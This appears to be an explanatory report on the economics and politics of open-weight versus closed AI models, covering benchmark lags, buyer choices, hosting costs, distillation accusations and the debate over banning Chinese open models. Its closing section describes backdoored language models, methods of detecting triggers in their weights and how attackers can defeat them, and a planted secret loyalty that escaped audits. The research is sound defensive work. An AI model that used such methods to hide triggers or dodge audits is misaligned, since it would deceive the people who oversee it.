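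One reason for the differences is that some tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar material, so public scores probably overstate the abilities of the models that are catching up.

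Training data also matters. Anyone can collect computer code from sites such as GitHub, but there is little similar data for tasks such as a long accounting job that involves several programs. For these, developers have to buy or build practice environments, simulated tasks that a model attempts repeatedly and is scored on. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and trailing labs, often Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. If so, trailing labs can eventually match most skills, but they take longer to match those that are expensive to train.

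Mozilla found that open-weight models match or nearly match closed models in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but trail them in reasoning, finding information in very long texts and complex tasks with many steps, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports. Mozilla also found that the gap narrowed from about 8 percentage points in January 2024 to close to zero in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 points by mid-2026, after closed developers pulled ahead with models that reason at length before answering.

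All these figures describe the best open-weight models, which few buyers can run themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's scores for smaller ones. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. By contrast, Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips. A hospital with one server is therefore further behind the frontier than Raschka's 93 days.

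Whether a lag of several months matters depends on the job. The research firm RedMonk argues that buyers care less about a model's rank than about whether it is good enough. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of the analysis, RedMonk took the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible threshold and judged that open-weight models had reached it by July 2026 at the latest. The argument is convincing for the hospital, because referral letters don't get harder to summarize each year. It is less convincing for a bank defending itself against hackers or a software company racing a competitor, since each needs a model at least as good as the other side's. On Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag in early 2026 was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

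### What buyers chose in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, most buyers who could easily switch to open-weight models stayed with closed ones, even though the open models were much cheaper and nearly as good. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied purchases on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models through one interface. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open models. Weighted by use, the open models' scores on a test of PhD-level science questions were about 90% of the closed models' scores.

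The two economists then estimated how much money buyers could have saved:

1. They looked for closed models for which a cheaper open model scored higher on the benchmarks.
2. They calculated what buyers would have paid if they had moved those tokens to the open model. The saving came to between $104 million and $146 million for 2025, or 57–80% of all spending on OpenRouter.
3. They applied a middle figure of roughly 70% to an outside estimate of the whole market, $35.1 billion, and got $24.8 billion.

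Other estimates of the market and the saving give totals from $20 billion to $48 billion. The calculation leaves out the cost of switching and treats models with the same benchmark scores as equal. If a closed model is more reliable in ways the benchmarks don't measure, the extra payment for it is still counted as a lost saving. The $24.8 billion is therefore better read as the extra amount buyers pay for reasons not reflected in list prices or benchmark scores, which may include good reasons as well as inertia. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software.

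*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that a year later, in August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that processed the most tokens that month. The 2025 figure covers all OpenRouter customers and the 2026 figure only those in the United States, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to account for a threefold rise.

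OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. It handled just under 1% of it in 2025, and people who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are more likely than most to switch. Its data leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic and people with ChatGPT subscriptions, but also companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Nagle and Yue thought that on balance OpenRouter probably overstated the share of open models, while the House committees investigating Chinese AI warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Nobody has good enough figures on private use to say who is right.

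Open models' share of tokens can also be much larger than their share of revenue. If closed models process 80 of every 100 tokens at six cents each, and open models process the other 20 at one cent each, closed models take in 480 cents and open models 20. Open models then earn 4% of the revenue, almost exactly what Nagle and Yue found. If open models processed 60 of the 100 tokens at the same prices, they would earn only 20% of the revenue.

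Business Standard notes that open models led OpenRouter by tokens in June 2026 but not by requests. A program that reads a large body of code can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions, and people use more of a model when it is cheap. Token shares show which models do the most work, but revenue shares are more relevant to market power because revenue helps pay for training the next model.

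### What three American companies gained

*Beijing's AI Playbook* gives details that usage statistics leave out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the report with the House committee on China on 20 November, after seven months of document requests and briefings. It covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen regard the spread of Chinese models as a security risk and want American alternatives, so they had a reason to choose striking examples, but much of the information came from the companies.

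Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A saving of one cent per summary would total about $900,000 a year. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models. It told US lawmakers that closed models offered "limited flexibility" compared with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones, which it can adapt to its own data.

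DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which cost at least $5,000 to run. The company said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. This is some of the best available evidence on switching, and it shows that lock-in can persist even when a model is open-weight. Engineers who build a system around one model's behavior have to adjust and retest it for another, whoever owns the weights. But DoorDash could keep running the old model during the switch, without having to finish before a provider retired it.

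Anysphere built Composer 2, its main in-house model for Cursor, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This let it offer a specialized coding model without paying to train one from scratch, and made it less dependent on companies such as Anthropic, which sells a competing tool, Claude Code. The open weights gave the closed providers a new competitor, but Composer 2 is proprietary, so Cursor's users got another closed model. The public learned that it was based on Kimi K2.5 only when an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

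Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* notes that SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, is developing its own Grok models.

The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That figure is the extreme case and compares prices for hosted access. Uren points out that the report did not calculate the cost of running a model on a company's own machines, which includes paying for idle chips and maintenance staff. A company with steady, heavy demand like Airbnb's can spread those costs over many requests. The hospital might use its server for two hours a day and end up paying more per letter than Moonshot would charge.

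### Why other buyers stay with closed models

A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price if a person has to correct the mistakes. Suppose a closed model does a programming job for $3 and an open one does it for 50 cents, and the engineer who checks the result costs her employer $90 an hour. The $2.50 saving covers 100 seconds of her time, so the open model costs more overall if its errors take her two minutes longer to fix. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says he still pays for the most capable model despite open models' progress, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

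Support and liability favour closed providers too. A company that downloads weights becomes responsible for security, updates and regulatory compliance, and it may have no outside help when the system fails. A closed provider can promise in a contract to keep the service running and to cover some legal claims. Hosts of open-weight models can offer similar contracts, much as Red Hat sells support for the free operating system Linux. But Eastwood writes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the market for such services is less mature, and quotes Nagle on how companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model and find it costly to move. Other companies stay with closed models because they wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public.

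In late 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* found that some organizations also rule out Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. That left them with weaker open-weight models. A year later, the best American open-weight model still ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in an independent ranking that the House committees cite. Ergo came out after the committees' report and may give these organizations a better option.

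A provider's power depends partly on why its customers stay. If they stay because its model saves them time, the provider is being paid for quality and will lose them if a competitor does better, but if they are locked in, it can raise prices without improving its product. Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate these causes in their data.

Most large companies can probably use a mix of closed and open models. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 73% of large enterprises used closed models and 57% used open ones, so at least 30% used both. A company that already runs both can move a task from one to the other when prices change, which gives it bargaining power with closed providers even if it currently spends little on open models.

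### Competition between hosts

Only a closed model's owner and licensed partners can sell access to it. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers could get GPT-5 from two companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, but DeepSeek-V3 from 16, according to Nagle and Yue. A host that doubled its price for DeepSeek-V3 would lose its customers to the other 15. This competition is the main reason open models are cheap, and it protects buyers who can't run a large model themselves.

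The largest new models come with more conditions. @IT reports that Moonshot restricts which large companies may host Kimi K3, and that Alibaba allows unrestricted commercial use of a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max but not of the largest. RedMonk found that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had the same exclusive control over the model as any closed provider.

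Prices for the strongest open-weight models are correspondingly higher. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of similar ability, and about a third as much as the stronger Claude Fable 5. These savings are far smaller than the sixfold average price gap of 2025 or the committees' thirtyfold extreme. In 2026, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than the $1.25 and $10 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5 in November 2025. Amazon's Ergo, by contrast, launched at a tenth of the price of the closed models that outperform it, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

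### How bond markets moved around model releases

Financial markets offer indirect evidence on whether open and closed models have different economic effects. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He tracked yields on US government bonds (the interest rates investors earn on them) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after.

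Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight release. Corporate bonds showed a similar pattern. The difference did not seem to depend on how capable a model was or, among the open releases, on whether its developer was Chinese.

Yields tend to rise when investors expect faster growth or when companies borrow more. Open releases might therefore lead investors to expect that more firms will share in the gains from AI or borrow to build their own systems. But the study's results don't show which of these explanations is right, and they don't rule out several others, including changed beliefs about extremely good or bad outcomes from AI.

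The releases also may not have moved yields at all. The method assumes that developers did not happen to release models when other news was moving yields. Each window covers about six weeks, many windows overlap, and there are only 47 releases. Björkegren used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, and the contrast between open and closed releases held in most of his checks. In some tests, however, he could not clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the general trend.

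Share prices would be better evidence of closed providers' power. If investors expected open models to erode big technology companies' profits, those companies' shares should do worse around open releases. Björkegren found some sign of this, mainly in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

### What has happened to prices and terms

Mozilla estimates that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to mid-2026. It gives open models much of the credit, because Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models cut prices sharply in 2024 and forced others to follow. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered prices anyway, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. Björkegren cites more neutral evidence from Demirer and colleagues, who found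 that the market shares of open and closed models in one marketplace rise and fall with their relative prices and abilities, as one would expect if buyers treat them as substitutes.

Yet closed providers have not had to match open models' prices. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models hardly changed between May and September 2025, so the gap between open and closed stayed about the same. This is most likely because open models limit what a provider can charge for abilities it introduced some months ago, while it can still charge a premium for its newest ones. In July 2026 Anthropic could charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 because no open-weight model was as good. It had less freedom in pricing Opus 4.8 once Kimi K3 offered similar ability at half the price.

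Providers' control over terms weakens in a similar way. A hospital that objects to a provider's data storage rules can now use an open-weight model for its letters instead. For security teams, the best models were harder to replace. According to the House committees, five months after Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to chosen users, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits at a comparable level. By then Anthropic could restrict access to a better model, Mythos 5, but it had lost exclusive control over the first model's level of ability.

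## What stays in few hands when the weights are public

A customer who switches to an open-weight model no longer depends on Anthropic or OpenAI, but still needs chips to run it and, sooner or later, a developer to train a better one. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this point in an influential *Nature* article of 2024, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They agree that people can examine, reuse and extend published models more easily. They deny that this is enough to spread power:

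1. Developing and running a large model takes data, human labour, software tools and computing power as well as weights.
2. A few large companies control most of these resources, and publishing weights hands none of them over.
3. The same companies own many of the products through which AI reaches the public.
4. Open release therefore leaves most power where it was, and can even add to it when outsiders improve a company's models and tools for nothing.

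An earlier draft, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, contrasts AI with ordinary software. A programmer with a laptop can change Linux and run the result, but AI needs "specialized and costly resources" that few programmers have. The argument depends mainly on this last claim, which is much truer of some resources than others.

### From chips to customers

Chips are the most concentrated resource. In one quarter of late 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion, about twelve times rival AMD's $4.3 billion, which included ordinary server processors. Google and Amazon also design AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the leading chips of all four, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

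These companies, along with the governments that regulate them, control how many chips a developer can get, but they can't read a hospital's letters or change a model's answers. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required certain overseas data centres to get permission before they rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. If it loses that access completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The rule doesn't affect copies of Kimi K3 that other people already hold.

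Chinese developers are working with Huawei on an alternative. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says he expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use, directly or indirectly, to control its chips. CUDA is free to use but proprietary. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigned for open weights in July 2026, an Anthropic employee asked why he didn't open CUDA too, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). Huang has a commercial reason to favour open weights, because everyone who downloads a large model has to buy or rent chips. 张 argues that the companies selling computing power gain the most from K3's release.

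K3's launch also showed that CUDA has competitors. On the day the weights appeared, vLLM, an open source program for running models, supported K3 on both Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei announced support for its own chips. But vLLM's *Kimi K3* explains that some of the program's fastest code works only on Nvidia's newest chips, and that the AMD version from launch day lacked later fixes. AI may weaken CUDA's advantage by making it easier to write fast code for other chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's own work of this kind late in development.

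Most organizations rent their chips from cloud companies. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took a little over 60% of cloud infrastructure spending in late 2025. Smaller companies compete with them to host open-weight models. Five of these companies, including Fireworks and DigitalOcean, were ready to run K3 on the first day.

The labour behind a model includes labelling examples, rating answers and screening out toxic text. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers did this screening for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Such low pay raises serious questions of fairness, but cheap labour gives no developer much advantage over another. Paying doctors and programmers to write difficult problems costs far more. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that work, but a rival who wants to train a better model must pay for similar work or copy answers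 from a model whose developer has already paid for it.

Finally, having the weights doesn't give a company customers. Microsoft can put an AI assistant into Office, and Google can put one into Search, without persuading anyone to install anything. A start-up that builds an equally good assistant on K3 avoids most of the cost of the model, but it still has to pay the full cost of getting noticed.

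### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in four bits each:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token. It has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through 16 of them. But the next token may need different experts, so a fast server has to keep all 896 in its chips' memory.

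Eight chips with 192 gigabytes each hold 1.536 terabytes, slightly less than the 1.56 terabytes the full package takes up because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision. The server also needs working memory for the text in each conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that the model "can barely fit" on eight of Nvidia's larger B300 chips.

| Chips | Memory per chip | Total memory | Can it run K3? |
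|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 1.54 TB | No |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | Yes, with little room to spare |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | Yes |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 3.07 TB | Yes |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 2.56 TB | Yes, though vLLM does not list it |

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. The hosting company Northflank treats this as advice for busy commercial services, where fast links between chips matter a lot, rather than as a minimum.

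Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimates that a server able to run K3 would cost 100 to 200 million yen, very roughly a million dollars. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on the 32 older H100 chips in the table for $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. At that rate, using the chips for a full year would cost about $561,000.

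Suppose a hospital wants K3 to summarize 1,000 referral letters a day. Renting Hyperstack's chips for two hours a day would cost about $47,000 a year. Moonshot's own service would charge 3.3 cents per letter, or about $12,000 a year, if each letter has 1,000 tokens and each answer has 2,000, including the model's reasoning. Both options are far cheaper than owning the server, but both require sending the letters outside the hospital. A large company or university could afford to run K3 privately, but most single hospitals could not justify the expense for this job.

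People who want help with simple tasks, such as summarizing a letter, probably don't need to run K3. The older Kimi K2.6 runs on four B200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, and many models that can summarize a letter are much smaller. Hosting K3 for others does not require a giant company. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a self-funded host got the model working on two eight-chip machines. Moonshot's licence also favours small hosts, which fall below its revenue threshold.

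### Who supplies the models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the American company whose website is the main place to share open-weight models. Several of the researchers work there, which gave them access to its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025.

Raw download counts are misleading because software often fetches old models automatically. vLLM's own testing system, for example, repeatedly downloads a small Meta model that few people still use. The researchers therefore:

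- counted no more than one download per user per day
- dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads
- for many of the trends, counted a download only if the model was less than a year old
- in some analyses, credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. In 2021 the HHIs for developers and countries were both between about 0.3 and 0.6 on the study's scale of 0 to 1, or 3,000 to 6,000 on the usual scale. Both were well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

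Then Stability AI released its image model, Stable Diffusion, and thousands of volunteers began making versions of it for particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. By 2025 the three American companies had only a marginal share.

Concentration started to rise again in 2025, this time around Chinese developers. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14% of downloads, and China's share passed that of the United States, 17.1% to 15.8%. But nearly 58% of downloads went to models from unaffiliated users and international or online groups, which the study does not assign to a country, so China's narrow lead is only within the remaining 42%.

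Much of the growth went to intermediaries, which repackage other developers' models. A common service is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a laptop. Three such groups had more than 22% of recent downloads. They influence which models ordinary users can run easily, but they depend on companies such as Alibaba for the models they repackage, so their share partly reflects how popular those models are.

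As more people became able to run and adapt models, developers revealed less about how they made them. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so users increasingly could not check what their models had learned from.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A host may download K3 once and answer millions of requests with it, while a hobbyist may download ten models and delete them the next day. The data also leave out closed models, so the HHI among open models can fall while closed providers earn nearly all the revenue, as they did in 2025.

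Size matters even more for the argument about power. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and K3 is about 7,000 times larger. The average rose from 827 million in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median hardly changed, which suggests that a minority of well-equipped users account for most of the growth. The study is good evidence that many developers make small models, but it provides much less evidence about the few organizations able to train something like K3.

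### The decision to release

Those few organizations also choose what to publish. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to open source AI and presented its Llama models as a foundation for others to build on. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. It later published weights for Muse Spark Open, but not for the more advanced Muse Wonder.

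Companies that had built products on Llama could keep using the versions they had, because Meta could not recall a published model. But they had no say in Meta's change of direction. Meta could withhold the next model, and most of these companies could not afford to train a successor themselves. The loss to users grew as newer models overtook Llama.

Other developers also publish selectively. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, two days before it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Releasing only weaker models gives a company many of the advantages of openness, such as goodwill and outside improvements, without creating a free competitor to its best product. Smith and colleagues warn that large companies can use selective openness to steer technical standards and strengthen their market position.

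Governments can also influence the decision. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already public through open source releases would be exempt, and new open source exports would get simplified licensing.

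The draft is therefore fairly generous to open release, but it would still require a simplified licence, which Beijing could formally delay or refuse. Since most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, a stricter policy there would give companies such as Airbnb fewer models to choose from, though they could keep the ones they already have.

### The dispute over distillation

Open-weight developers may also depend on their closed competitors. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can replace expensive human work and some of the computing needed for trial and error. If open-weight developers need distillation to keep up, closed providers can slow them down by guarding their models more carefully.

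In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. By September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and connected part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

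The most specific accusation came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, in July. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Kratsios objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale, and called distillation itself vital to open innovation.

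Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to the lack of published evidence.

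Some public evidence connects K3 to Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or picked it up from the web.

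The dates also limit what Kratsios's claim can mean. The public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access. That is far too little time to train a model of this size from scratch on Fable's answers, but enough to affect the last stage of training.

If exchanges average 1,000 tokens, the reported 200 million exchanges amount to 200 billion tokens, divided among several developers. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Copied answers could therefore supply only a small part of the text that gives a model its general abilities, but they could make up much of the smaller, carefully chosen set used to train it for particular tasks.

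Later reporting suggests that access to closed models does matter at that stage. A person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's GLM-5.5 model. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become common in Chinese industry, mostly for training smaller models. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

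Several Chinese developers therefore probably collected Claude's answers in bulk, but nobody has shown how much of K3's ability came from those answers. If the contribution was large, the gap between open and closed models could widen as safeguards improve. The delays reported in November may be an early sign of this, but they coincided with the new chip restrictions, so the two effects are hard to separate.

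American developers can depend on Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot's models also come with restrictions when other companies host them. The terms for Kimi models on Databricks, an American data company, forbid customers to use the models' output to train a competing model.

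### Why a partial spread of power still matters

Widder, Whittaker and West are right that publishing weights leaves chips, customers and the ability to train new models mostly with the companies that already had them. But a customer can gain a good deal without being independent at every layer. In July 2026, Fortune listed prices per million output tokens of $50 for Claude Fable 5, $15 for K3, $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Model developers offered customers these very different prices even though Nvidia dominated chips.

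The companies that control the different layers also have different interests. Nvidia wants as many models in use as possible, cloud companies want to host them, and Anthropic wants customers to pay for its own models. In June, one letter from the US Commerce Department to one company cut off every user of Fable 5. To stop the use of K3, a government would have to shut down every host and private server with a copy, including those in other countries. The US government could probably shut down most American hosting of K3, which would hurt small customers badly. An organization with its own chips could keep running the model, though perhaps not lawfully.

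That protection lasts only while the model is good enough for the job. Users who need a better one still depend on the few companies that can train it and decide whether to publish its weights.

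## The argument that open release makes AI safer

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington. Within days, reporters learned that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the administration was also weighing sanctions against Chinese developers it accused of distillation. Technology companies responded that open release makes AI safer as well as cheaper. They argued that outsiders find faults in models they can download, that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

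### The letter of 24 July

Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter signed by 25 companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir among the signatories and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, but Anthropic had still not signed.

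Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it and modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories consider a ban the wrong response. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

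Most of the signatories, including chip and cloud companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, stood to gain from open models. Replit's president told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that the company, which builds a programming service on other companies' models, welcomed the "price pressure" from China. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since it mostly sells closed models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI didn't want the government deciding which models a company may offer, a reasonable worry a month after the suspension of Fable 5.

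A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that cheap open models could reduce their profits. The White House adviser David Sacks had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

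### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published an answer by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He fears two things:

- **Authoritarian governments with the strongest AI.** China's government, or another, might build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for lasting military superiority or extreme repression. This is his main concern. Whether such a government publishes the weights is irrelevant to it, and the most dangerous model might be one that it trains in secret for its army and security services.
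- **Misuse and misalignment.** People might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the models themselves may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Here Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier, because safeguards are hard to apply, nobody can monitor use, and a developer cannot withdraw the weights.

A ban on use by American businesses would address neither danger, he argued, since the people who plan such attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

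1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei believes that China cannot train stronger models than the United States without American chips.
2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones despite the shortage of chips.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

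The first two measures would also hold back the developers of the strongest open-weight models, so his reply does not remove the suspicion about motives. But OpenAI signed the letter even though it sells the same kind of product as Anthropic, so business interest doesn't fully predict who took which side.

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagreed about less than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal measures are the right way to deal with distillation. He rejected the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they offered no measurements.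 Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question.

### What researchers can learn from the weights

Backdoors are a good test of whether outsiders can find faults in a model. Someone who trains or fine-tunes a model can plant a backdoor, which makes it behave normally until a certain phrase appears and then do what the attacker chose. Ordinary use would almost never reveal it. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them.

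Outsiders who have the weights can look for such a trigger directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

The two models in that study were tiny, though. Kimi K3 has more than 7,000 times as many parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also train a model to defeat it. In eight models that Khilar trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, but it no longer stood out overall. Khilar identifies the cause but has no fix.

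Microsoft has a scanner that runs the suspect model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. It caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases and may miss a trigger that depends on context, so a model that passes could still be poisoned.

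A person can have all of a model's weights and still misread them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The first 10–20% of the model's layers combine the separate tokens into a signal, and the middle layers carry it in a form unrelated to the one the model normally uses to represent a language. A standard probe, which guesses the language from the model's internal numbers, therefore kept indicating English until late in the process, even though the model was about to answer in French. An auditor who relied on that probe would have seen nothing wrong and, unlike the researchers, usually wouldn't know the trigger in advance.

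Auditors who can only send prompts may do even worse. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five standard query techniques never exposed a secret loyalty planted in a model until the auditors knew whom it served.

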